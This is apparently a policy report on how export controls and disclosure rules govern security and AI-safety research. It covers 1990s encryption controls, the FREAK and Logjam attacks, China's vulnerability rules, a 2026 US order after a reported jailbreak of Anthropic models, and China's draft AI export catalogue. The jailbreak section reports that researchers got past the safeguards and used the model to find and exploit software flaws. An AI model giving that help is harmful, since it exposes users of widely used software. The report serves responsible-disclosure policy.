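Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in court after officials told him he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him. Judge Fletcher held that the rules required a licence for scientific expression, gave officials boundless discretion and lacked adequate safeguards. She compared cryptographers' source code to mathematicians' equations, according to RCFP's *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption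 policy*. The government argued that source code also makes a computer do something, as a device does. Even a judge who joined the majority saw merit in the view that source code often isn't expressive, according to Internet Library, a website that summarises court decisions.

The decision is well known but weak as a precedent. The court withdrew the opinion in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Before the panel could do so, the government announced that it would change the rules, and in January 2000 it exempted publicly available source code from licensing.

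By then the government had been relaxing its export controls for several years. In 1996 it moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's controls. It also let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. It dropped that condition in 1998, and in 2000 it allowed the export of most products with keys of any length after a technical review. American companies had argued that they were losing sales to foreign competitors. A 1999 survey by George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

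### The weak modes that stayed behind

In the 1990s, American websites had to accept weak "export" encryption so that foreign customers could use them. Many servers still accepted it in 2015, long after the export rules had gone. When a browser connects to a secure site, the two first agree on how to encrypt the connection. An attacker on the same network could intercept the browser's opening message and replace its request for strong encryption with a request for export encryption. The server then used a 512-bit public key, which is much weaker than it sounds because an attacker can exploit the key's mathematical structure instead of trying every value.

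Researchers disclosed two such attacks in 2015. FREAK, disclosed in March, affected RSA key exchange, and Logjam, disclosed in May, affected Diffie-Hellman key exchange (Bassill, 2015). The FREAK researchers demonstrated their attack on the NSA's public website, breaking its 512-bit key with about $100 of rented computing.

*Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, showed why the Logjam attack was practical. Most of the work of breaking a connection depends on a large prime number, and many servers used the same one. After about a week of computing for one common prime, the team could break each connection that used it in about a minute. This let them attack 80% of the servers that still supported the export mode of Diffie-Hellman key exchange.

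Both attacks worked against Americans whose browsers had never requested weak encryption. The controls were the only reason to build the old modes, but other failures also contributed. Software companies had 15 years to remove those modes, and some browsers wrongly accepted keys they hadn't requested.

### The intelligence agencies' case

The agencies knew that a foreign government could write its own encryption software. They mainly wanted to stop strong encryption from becoming an automatic feature of ordinary products, because most people, including many criminals and officials, use whatever comes with their computers. The controls had some success by that standard. A National Research Council committee, most of whose members had received classified briefings, concluded in 1996 that the controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption abroad. It also found that they had weakened products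 sold in the United States, because companies preferred to make a single version. The committee recommended relaxing the controls gradually.

Supporters of the controls can reasonably argue that reading foreign messages for several years was worth some lost sales. Opponents reply that the rules burdened honest companies while serious adversaries got around them. Outsiders can't settle this, because the value of what the NSA read is secret. But the agencies' 1990s estimate of the harm couldn't have included the FREAK and Logjam attacks, which nobody had discovered yet.

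### The Wassenaar rule that caught defenders

The Wassenaar controls were a response to European companies selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. In December 2013, the member states agreed to control such exports. They defined "intrusion software" as software that evades monitoring or defeats a computer's protections to extract data or run outside instructions. To spare researchers, they did not control intrusion software itself, only the products that create, deliver or command it and the technology for developing it.

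Security researchers objected that they also exchanged this technology when they repaired flaws. A company often can't fix a flaw until someone shows it a working attack and explains how the attack gets past its protections. Companies that test their customers' networks also use software that creates and delivers attacks. The controls exempted information in the public domain, as American export rules still do. A researcher could therefore publish an attack without a licence, where criminals could read it, but might need a licence to explain it privately to a foreign company that could fix the flaw.

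The US Commerce Department's draft of May 2015 made these problems worse. It required licences for exports to every country except Canada and said they would usually be refused for products that used undisclosed flaws. An American company might have needed a licence to discuss an attack with its own foreign employees, even inside the United States. The department received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and Google said it might need thousands of licences. The same year, Hewlett-Packard pulled out of sponsoring a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of Japan's version of the rules.

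The United States abandoned the draft and renegotiated the control with the other members. In December 2017 they exempted technology that people exchange to get a flaw fixed or respond to an attack. The amended control took effect in American law in March 2022.

Export controls have had little visible effect on the spyware trade. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence and revoked it only in 2016, after leaked documents revealed the company's customers. Other suppliers worked from countries outside the arrangement. Human rights groups still favour controls, with better drafting and stricter licensing. Many security companies concluded that a rule should depend on the buyer and the use, because attackers and defenders rely on the same techniques. Research on jailbreaks is also useful to both.

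### China's rules on software flaws

China's rules took effect in September 2021. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), a law firm's summary, sets out the main duties. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days and arrange a timely repair. Researchers generally can't publish a flaw before the maker has dealt with it. They also can't give undisclosed details to anyone abroad except the product's maker. A Chinese researcher who finds a flaw in Windows can therefore tell Microsoft but can't privately warn a foreign hospital that uses Windows.

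China says it wants flaws found and repaired quickly. *China's vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first*, a commentary in the Australian publication The Strategist, adds that Chinese leaders consider flaws a strategic resource that foreign adversaries could use against China. The reporting system may also help Chinese defenders. In *Sleight of hand*, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) point out that security companies with access to the reports could learn to detect attacks before a repair exists, but they couldn't confirm that companies have this access.

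An early test involved Log4j, a free program that developers have built into thousands of products to record what those products do. On 24 November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese technology group Alibaba's cloud division, reported a serious flaw to the American foundation that supports Log4j. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an American government inquiry, reports that the foundation was still preparing its repair when a post about the flaw appeared on Chinese social media on 9 December. The foundation released the repair the next day. Alibaba told the ministry about the flaw on 13 December, 19 days after telling the foundation.

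The ministry then suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months, according to Chinese reports cited in ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. Alibaba Cloud said it hadn't realised at first how severe the flaw was and hadn't shared information about it in time, according to the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

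It isn't clear that Alibaba Cloud broke the rules, since Log4j wasn't its product. The law firm Linklaters reads them as only encouraging companies to report flaws in products they merely use. The Cyber Safety Review Board thought the duty to report could apply because Alibaba's own products contained Log4j. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, says network operators must also report to the ministry within two days. A company that doesn't know which reading officials will apply has good reason to tell the ministry at once. Chinese officials told the board that Alibaba's report to the foundation was "worthy of recognition" but didn't answer the board's question about a penalty. The board feared the episode would discourage other researchers from reporting flaws to the people who can fix them.

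### Do Chinese agencies use the reports for attack?

This question can't be answered from the Log4j case, because the board found no evidence that any state had exploited the flaw before 9 December, and the ministry learned of it from Alibaba only after the fix was released.

Cary and Del Rosso found that the ministry must share reports with China's national emergency response centre for computer networks. The centre's partners include a known military contractor and an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The Ministry of State Security also runs a separate, older database, to which 151 companies must together report at least 1,955 flaws a year. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found statistical signs that the database's operators had delayed publishing serious flaws while Chinese hackers used them.

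Other evidence is suggestive. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese hacking groups were using more previously unknown flaws and called the new rules a likely cause, though Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. The emergency response centre's public database listed only ten flaws in industrial control systems in 2022, compared with a few hundred a year from 2018 to 2020. If the ministry had been telling manufacturers about such flaws, more of them should have appeared in the database once fixes were ready. At least one foreign company that reported flaws in its own products to the ministry said it received no reports in return.

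The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a report to the US Congress, says outright that the state security ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government. That is plausible, and the 2017 findings support it for the older database. The public evidence that agencies with hacking missions can get the compulsory reports is stronger than the evidence that they have used them.

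The United States also keeps some flaws secret for its own spies to use. One that the NSA had exploited for years leaked in 2017, and hackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. American restrictions have also reduced reporting. Cary and Del Rosso cite the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022), which found that some Chinese companies reported far fewer flaws after the United States put them on a trade blacklist. Each government can cite the other's conduct as a reason to keep the flaws it finds secret. *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) describes a report suggesting that the United States must strengthen its own supply of attacks to remain competitive.

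### How long can a government hold a method back?

The American export controls delayed some people much more than others. Cryptographers abroad could read the main ideas as soon as Americans could. Ordinary web users waited about five years for full-strength encryption, from the first secure browsers in the mid-1990s until 2000, although by 1998 an Australian programmer was offering a free patch that added it to the export version of Netscape. There is no clear record that the Wassenaar controls delayed anyone's knowledge. China's rules mostly delay publication until a repair is ready. Cary and Del Rosso say nobody knows how long repairs take in China, but it may well be longer than the nine days that an American security company reported for flaws catalogued in the US system in 2018 and 2019. The missing reports on industrial systems suggest that some delays are much longer.

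Methods that their owners kept secret sometimes lasted longer, as these examples show.

| Method | Who had it first | How others got it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The RSA type of encryption | British intelligence, 1973 | Rediscovered at MIT, 1977 | 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis, used to attack ciphers and to design stronger ones | IBM, 1974 | Rediscovered by Israeli researchers, 1990 | 16 years |
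| RC4, a cipher in early web browsers | RSA Data Security, 1987 | Leaked online, 1994 | 7 years |
| Training a model to reason before it answers | OpenAI, launched September 2024 | DeepSeek published its own method, January 2025 | 4 months |

These are well-known cases, not a representative sample, and the last gap is measured from the product's launch, not from OpenAI's discovery. OpenAI had also announced that it used reinforcement learning, so DeepSeek knew roughly what the approach was and that it worked, whereas British intelligence hadn't revealed that its method existed. A company that sells an AI product can rarely keep the existence of its method secret, and its competitors are usually working on the same problems and can hire its staff.

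Estimates of the gap between developers suggest similar delays. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that the gap between the best closed and open models was four to eight months at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

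Both figures measure what models can do, not how long a secret lasts. The followers could read many of the leaders' papers and train on answers from the leaders' models, so strict secrecy might have kept them further behind. The gap could also be longer for protective techniques, because developers have less commercial reason to look for them. Some Chinese models lacked good safeguards years after the methods became public, so a missing defence abroad doesn't show that secrecy worked.

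Some parts of an AI defence are nevertheless easier to control than encryption was. A browser with encryption had to run on the user's computer, where anyone could examine its code. An AI company can run a filter on its own servers and keep the code, the trained model and the training data there. A government could therefore restrict a finished filter more easily than the idea behind it.

Slow rule-making limits what a government could achieve with such restrictions. The Wassenaar members took four years to correct their definition of intrusion software, and the United States took more than eight to bring the control into force. If developers rediscover most AI methods within a year, a rule written at that pace would mainly restrict methods that other countries already had.

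## What do American and Chinese rules now keep from leaving the country?

American export rules don't apply to research that is already public, and a Chinese draft from October 2026 would make a similar exception for AI technology. Both countries can still restrict unpublished code, private explanations and access to some models. In June 2026 the United States blocked foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models after researchers reportedly found a way around a safeguard. The Chinese draft would restrict some protective techniques directly, by requiring licences for the most accurate tools that detect AI-generated content and banning the export of certain others.

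### What American rules leave free

The Commerce Department controls exports of most civilian technology, including technology that also has military uses, through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These rules cover knowledge as well as goods, so explaining a method by phone to someone abroad can count as an export.

The rules don't cover published information. Authors publish something when they make it available to the public without restricting its further distribution, for example in a journal, at a conference open to anyone interested, or on a public website. Published software is also exempt, apart from some encryption software. If an American researcher puts a filter's code online, a Chinese military laboratory can download it and nobody needs an export licence. Before publication, an author who intends to make a paper public can also send the manuscript to foreign co-authors,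 reviewers and conference organisers without a licence.

The rules also exempt fundamental research, which can be theoretical or applied. It means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The exemption covers what they learn during the work if they intend to publish it. A Chinese doctoral student at an American university can therefore help develop a defence against jailbreaks before the first paper appears. Research at a company laboratory can qualify too, if the researchers are free to publish.

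This exemption reflects a policy from the Cold War. In the early 1980s American officials worried that the Soviet Union was getting military technology from open research. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences concluded in 1982 that very little of this technology was leaking through universities. In September 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which says that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control over federally funded research at a university or laboratory, the government should classify that research. The directive thus discourages keeping unclassified research from foreigners.

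NSDD-189 gives researchers less protection than its reputation suggests. It allows restrictions that Congress has put into law, and any president can replace it. It also covers fundamental research but not industrial development and design, which companies usually keep to themselves. Much of the work on safeguards for commercial chatbots is industrial development and design.

### Where the freedom stops

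Anthropic's paper on its filter is public, but Sharma and colleagues left out certain details for security reasons. Those details are company know-how, and the EAR apply to them. Anthropic doesn't need a licence each time it shares them, because a company generally needs one for technology that is on no control list only if the technology is going to an embargoed country such as Iran or North Korea, to certain military users, or to an organisation on the department's Entity List. The department put Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, on that list in January 2025, when the company was still called Zhipu. An American company would therefore need a licence to send Z.ai an unpublished filter, but Z.ai can download a published one.

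A contract can also end the exemption for fundamental research. If a company pays a university to test a safeguard and keeps the right to veto publication, the researchers have accepted a commercial restriction, and the EAR apply to their results. A brief review to protect a patent or remove the sponsor's confidential information doesn't end the exemption. The exemption covers only what the research produces, so any controlled source code the company lends the university for the tests remains controlled.

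US law treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents or refugees. It has little effect on most protective techniques at present because they aren't on any control list. But if the government adds a technique to a list, a company may need permission to let its engineers who are foreign nationals continue working on it.

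Export rules can also cover help with using public information. An American may need a licence to help a Chinese military intelligence agency apply a published defence, even though the agency was free to read the paper.

### Closed weights and joint research

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open weights. Filters would have fallen far below the threshold. Alibaba's largest published filter, for example, has about 8 billion parameters. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. With the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba reported for the underlying model, this comes to about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a fiftieth of the threshold.

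The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, describes the rule as rescinded, but the law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis published by Mondaq (2026), says only that the administration has a policy of not enforcing it.

Some members of Congress want to restrict cooperation itself. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would ban trade in AI technology with China and bar Americans from AI research there or with Chinese organisations. The ban would probably cover joint work on safety. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027. The SAFE Research Act would have denied federal research money to scientists in any field who had recently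 worked with institutions in China or other rival states. The House added it to the annual defence bill in 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final version.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. It was an "is-informed" letter, with which the department can require one company to get a licence for particular exports without first making a general rule. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. National Law Review (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier AI model on national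 security grounds.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and offered Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a limited group. According to press reports that Mondaq summarises, an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way past the safeguards and could then use the model to discover unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. If that was right, a jailbreak could give any customer some of the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for the limited group.

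The government said it was concerned that foreign military intelligence services might benefit. Mayer Brown doubts the legal basis of the order but accepts that this concern had a factual basis in the public record, given the models' reported abilities. Acting quickly was also a reasonable aim, because a spy who already knew the method could have kept using it while Anthropic worked on a fix.

Anthropic called the problem narrow and said that the government hadn't provided detailed written support for the government's position. Both sides could have been right about the jailbreak, because a method that works only for finding and exploiting software flaws is narrow, but those flaws may be in programs that millions of people use. A written technical case could have addressed the harder question of whether the jailbreak gave attackers much that they couldn't get from other models.

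The department relied on its power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also relied on a rule that lets it require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown raises several objections to this reasoning. The department had previously controlled weights and source code, but never a model as such. It had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question over the internet receives an answer but not the model. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access to controlled items, which suggests it didn't already have that power. The rule on military intelligence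 also names particular countries, while the letter covered every foreigner, including Canadians.

These objections are serious, but the power to impose interim controls is broad, and Congress presumably granted it so that officials could deal with technologies that older rules didn't cover. A court might have settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside, arguing, among other things, that the department had exceeded its authority.

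On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. The same day, another AI developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names the government knew.

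The department lifted the controls around 1 July, less than three weeks after imposing them. A 6 July trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre (2026) lists the withdrawal among the week's American measures. Now that the order is gone, a court may never rule on its legality, and the department could try the same approach again. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead publish technical thresholds, so that developers know in advance which models concern it.

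### What a researcher who finds a jailbreak can learn from this

The order restricted access to the models, not research about them. If an American researcher had published the jailbreak, the EAR still would not have covered the published information. The case is therefore not a precedent for stopping a paper on a weak safeguard. But it shows that reporting a weakness can have consequences the finder never intended, such as hospitals and software companies losing a service when they had nothing to do with the attack.

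A developer that receives such a report can retrain the model, add a filter or suspend the affected feature, whereas an export order can only block access to the model. In this case the order also blocked Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom may have been able to help with the repair, and foreign testers who could have checked it. This is a good reason to tell the developer first, and to go to the government if the developer doesn't respond or the danger is too urgent to wait.

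The researcher could also document the jailbreak's scope by recording which requests it works on, how often it succeeds, which model and settings were used, and whether an older or open-weight model gives the same help. Officials could then compare a narrow remedy with a broad one. Without these facts, officials may assume the worst, and the developer may think the officials are exaggerating.

The threat of a shutdown could make companies less welcoming to outside testers. A developer might limit what testers may tell others, or classify a serious weakness as minor. After the Alibaba engineer reported the Log4j flaw, the Cyber Safety Review Board similarly feared that punishment would discourage people from reporting flaws to those who could fix them. One withdrawn order is weak evidence of a lasting effect, but a clear procedure for handling reports of weaknesses would make these reactions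 less likely.

### What China has proposed

Since 2001, China has published a catalogue of technologies that exporters may not send abroad or may send only with a licence. The Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology revise it from time to time. According to *AI出海与出口管制* (2026), a legal guide for manufacturers, the version in force since July 2025 already requires licences for some AI technologies, including systems that recommend content to individual users. The Commerce Ministry has since held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to a Reuters report discussed in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*.

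On 16 October 2026 the two ministries issued Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them related to AI. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts six of those 23 that nobody could export and 17 that would need a licence.

The AI entries include software agents, chip designs, computing clusters with more than 10,000 AI chips, voice recognition, translation between Chinese and ethnic minority languages, and models trained on data that the state classes as "core" or "important". The table shows the entries that matter most for protective techniques and draws mainly on Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

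| Technology | Threshold | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that verify whether content is AI-generated, for risks from sending Chinese network data abroad | At least 95% accuracy and recall | Ban |
| Other systems that detect AI-generated content | At least 98% accuracy and recall | Licence |
| Methods of hiding data in images and video | High performance | Licence |
| AI that helps to find software flaws | Specified benchmarks | Licence |
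| AI that writes malicious code and alters it to avoid detection | Specified thresholds, and able to attack critical, military or government systems | Ban |
| Core technology of large models, such as weights and source code | 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten | Licence |

The draft covers a large model if it meets any one of the three thresholds, according to analyses by both ChinaTalk and Jincheng Tongda & Neal. A rule that required all three would not yet have covered any Chinese model, because none released by 20 October had reached 10²⁶ operations. The largest were at about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of that threshold. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had passed 2 trillion parameters.

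The top-ten test could apply to many more models. Under the draft, a model can qualify through its overall performance, ability at a particular task, usage, training efficiency or *anquan*, which means both safety and security. A developer could therefore bring a fairly small model under the controls by making it one of the safest in the world. The licence would cover the source code and training methods as well as the weights, so it might include unpublished safety training methods. ChinaTalk points out that the draft names no ranking body and that rankings often differ.

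### Controls on detectors and watermarks

A detector's accuracy is the share of all items it classifies correctly, and its recall is the share of the fakes it finds. It makes sense to use both because a detector that labeled every image genuine would be 98% accurate on a collection with 2% fakes, but its recall would be zero.

Accuracy also depends on the images used in the test. Suppose a detector finds 99% of fakes and wrongly flags 3% of genuine images. On 500 fakes and 500 genuine images it makes 20 mistakes, so its accuracy is exactly 98% and its owner would need a licence. On 100 fakes and 900 genuine images it makes 28 mistakes, which lowers its accuracy to 97.2% and removes the need for a licence. Unless the final rules prescribe a test, an exporter could avoid the requirement by choosing one on which the detector scores below the threshold.

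The ban starts at a lower score than the licence requirement, but it covers only systems built to protect against risks from sending Chinese network data abroad. Such a system with a score of 96% would have to stay in China, while a general detector with the same score could be exported freely.

ChinaTalk places the detector controls between the entries that protect China's intellectual property and those that protect state security. A security reason is plausible, because a forger with a private copy of a detector can alter a fake until it passes, just as an attacker can practise on a published filter. A government that relies on the detector would lose some of its protection. Under the controls, foreign newspapers, courts and election officials may have to use less accurate tools or wait for a licence. American rules contain no similar control on detectors, so an American company could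 sell a better one to most of the world.

The entry on hiding data in images and video could restrict watermarks, because a watermark is hidden data. A Chinese company with a very robust watermark might need a licence before a foreign camera maker could build it into its cameras. Software that finds flaws helps both defenders who repair them and attackers who exploit them. The draft would require a licence for the best of this software and ban exports of the malicious code generators, which have much less defensive use.

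The Commerce Ministry defends the draft as routine, aimed at no country, and similar to what other large economies do. In answers reproduced by the technology site ITHome (2026), the ministry says malicious code generators could be used against critical infrastructure and could do harm if non-state groups or malicious organisations got them. It adds that most AI technology would remain free to export. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a commentary in the state-run Global Times, accuses foreign media of exaggerating the controls and ignoring what the draft leaves open.

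### The exemption for public technology

The draft excludes AI technology that is already in the public domain, for example through open-source release or an academic paper. Alibaba's filter, which anyone can download, should therefore be exempt whatever its scores. However, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) calls the exemption limited, and the exemption's wording leaves unclear how the draft treats technology that isn't public yet.

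For technologies that would need a licence, the Commerce Ministry promises an automatic one when the owner makes them open source. It says exporters could in effect send the technology as soon as they applied. The same treatment would apply to joint research that uses foreign resources and to work on international standards, so a Chinese watermark could still become part of a global standard. But the government would still learn of the release in advance and could later change the conditions. The ministry also promises extra support for technology sharing among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which could help poorer countries that want Chinese defences.

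Automatic licences wouldn't be available for banned technologies. If a researcher in Beijing wrote a paper on an unpublished verification system in the banned category, the method would be exempt once it was public, but publishing it might be a forbidden export. A cautious university would probably ask the ministry first. The American exemption is clearer on this point because it explicitly covers the steps leading to publication.

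China's draft is more permissive about remote use than the June order. The Commerce Ministry says foreigners could use a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface without a technology export licence. The developer would need a licence to install the model on computers abroad, though an automatic one might be available if the developer controlled those computers. A Chinese company could therefore keep its detector on its own servers in China and use it to check a foreign customer's images for fakes.

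### What applies already

The bans and licence requirements are only proposals, but a duty to register took effect on 16 October. Until the final catalogue is in force, exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign owner take control of it. The duty also covers exports already under way on that date. According to 經濟通's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), the exporter reports who will receive the technology, where, for what use and for roughly how much money.

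Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registration isn't a licence. Exporters have to decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. Publishing code doesn't clearly require registration, but the form covers exports made without a contract. ChinaTalk thinks this may refer to open-source releases and to code that a company shares with its foreign branches. It finds no precedent for such a duty in earlier revisions and believes the ministry wants better data before it settles the final rules.

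The draft may already be changing what companies do. Public technology would be exempt, so a developer has a reason to release a large model before the rules become final, as ChinaTalk notes. A developer that rushes may test the model's safeguards less.

The comment period ended on 15 November, and the ministries appear not to have issued a final version by early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), a note by a South Korean law firm posted on 1 December, says that the final scope will be decided after the comment period. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's note, posted on 3 December, still describes the changes as proposed. The registration duty continues until a final catalogue replaces the draft.

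### Five ways to share a defence

Under both countries' rules, it can be easier to publish a technique than to share it privately with one foreigner. Under the draft, a Chinese laboratory that has a general detector with 99% accuracy and recall could get an automatic licence to put it online, but might have to apply for an ordinary licence to supply it privately to an election commission in Kenya. An American company can publish a filter that anyone, including Z.ai, can download, but it needs a licence to send Z.ai the same filter in confidence. The rules therefore give researchers who want to help someone abroad a reason to publish, even when a private warning would be safer.

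The two countries' rules also differ on visiting researchers. The American rules clearly cover what a foreigner learns while in the United States. China's Export Control Law also covers giving controlled items to foreigners, but the AI draft is part of the separate technology catalogue, under which the Commerce Ministry mainly looks at whether restricted technology moves out of China. A foreign visitor who learns an unpublished method in Beijing may not be exporting it until she takes it home.

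The table assumes that the technique isn't secret or specially designed for weapons, and that China adopts its draft unchanged.

| What someone shares | United States | China under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| A paper | Free if public or submitted for open publication | Free once public; first publication of a banned technology is uncertain |
| Code | Free if public, apart from some encryption code; otherwise depends on the technology and recipient | Free if unlisted or already public; automatic licence to open-source technology that needs a licence |
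| A trained filter | Free if public; a private copy needs a licence for embargoed countries and listed organisations | Free if unlisted or already public; licence or ban if it meets the terms of an entry; remote use of restricted models is free |
| A private briefing | Free if it contains only public information; otherwise an export, usually without a licence unless the recipient or technology is restricted | Licence if it transfers unpublished restricted technology abroad; not allowed for banned technology |
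| A visiting researcher | Free for fundamental research; access to other controlled technology is a deemed export | Uncertain while the visitor is in China; taking restricted technology home would probably need a licence |

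## What happens when national restrictions meet the norms of open research?

American export rules don't restrict public research, but researchers rely on reviewers, editors and conferences to improve their work and get it noticed. Many of the organisations that provide these services are American and must obey American sanctions. In March 2026 NeurIPS, one of the leading AI conferences, announced that it couldn't accept papers from sanctioned institutions. Chinese scientific societies called for a boycott. Four days after the announcement, NeurIPS apologised, said the rule had gone further than the law required, and dropped most of it. An engineering society had made a similar mistake with Huawei in 2019.

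### What openness asks of researchers

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of scientific norms in 1942. Under the norm he called communism, findings belong to the whole community. A scientist gets credit for a discovery but no right to stop others from using it. Under another norm, universalism, scientists judge a claim without regard to its author's nationality, race or religion. Scientists don't always follow these ideals. When Ian Mitroff interviewed 42 scientists who had studied rocks from the Apollo missions, he found that many of them also saw a place for secrecy.

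UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding Recommendation on Open Science in 2021. It calls for access to be as open as possible but allows proportionate and justified restrictions on grounds that include national security, privacy and intellectual property. The United States wasn't a member in 2021, rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of 2026.

AI researchers commonly post papers online before reviewers have approved them, often with the code. In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) allows these preprints, encourages authors to submit code and expects enough detail for others to reproduce the results. But it also says that authors who expose a security flaw should follow the owner's disclosure procedure, and that models with a high risk of misuse need safeguards on release.

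Those exceptions depend on what the research could be used for. A rule based on where the author works is harder to reconcile with open science, because it excludes useful defences and dangerous methods alike.

### Which institutions the NeurIPS rule covered

In the handbook it released on 23 March, NeurIPS said that American law barred it from providing services, including peer review, editing and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions. According to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), the conference had never before explicitly tied submissions to sanctions. The handbook linked to a government search tool for checking who was affected, but press accounts disagree about which lists the tool covered.

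The apology on NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* page says only that the tool was "significantly broader" than the law required. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* and *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), a blog analysis that quotes the original text, both identify it as the search tool of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that administers sanctions. It covers Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), with whom Americans may do almost no business, but also lists with much narrower effects. One of these lists covers companies that the US government links to China's military or surveillance industries, and only bars Americans from trading in their securities.

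WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* reports instead that the database included the Commerce Department's Entity List, which OFAC's tool doesn't search. The Entity List includes major Chinese universities, so a rule that covered it would have affected many more authors. The evidence better supports OFAC's tool, since two accounts name it and one of them quotes the handbook.

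Other reports confuse the lists. An AI-generated summary on Caixin's page puts Huawei and SenseTime among the Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), but they are on the list that restricts securities trading. Global Times presents the revised wording, which mentions only SDNs, as the original. These errors obscure the effect of NeurIPS's correction on Huawei, which the original wording covered and the revised wording does not.

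| List | What it restricts | Chinese examples | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDNs (Treasury) | Almost all dealings, including services | 873 entities, by Global Times' count | Covered | Covered |
| Chinese military-industrial companies (Treasury) | Trading in the companies' securities | Huawei, SMIC, SenseTime | Covered, if the link led to OFAC's tool | Not covered |
| Entity List (Commerce) | Exports of goods, software and technology | Huawei, Z.ai, Harbin Institute of Technology | Disputed, probably not covered | Not covered |

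### The boycott and the apology

On 25 March the China Computer Federation (CCF), a society for computer scientists, asked Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. It threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues, which Chinese universities use to decide promotions. Two days later the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a government-affiliated federation, stopped funding travel to the conference. It also said NeurIPS papers accepted in 2026 would not count as achievements in its own programmes.

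Researchers elsewhere objected as well. WIRED found at least six scholars who had publicly declined to be area chairs, who oversee reviews for a group of papers. One of them, Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois, asked why no other major machine learning conference had such a policy. Six is a small number compared with the 1,985 area chairs NeurIPS counted in 2025, but a full Chinese boycott would have been very damaging. Tsinghua University alone appeared on 390 of that year's 5,290 papers.

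NeurIPS apologised on 27 March and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. The boycott probably made it act faster, though it would have had reason to correct the mistake anyway.

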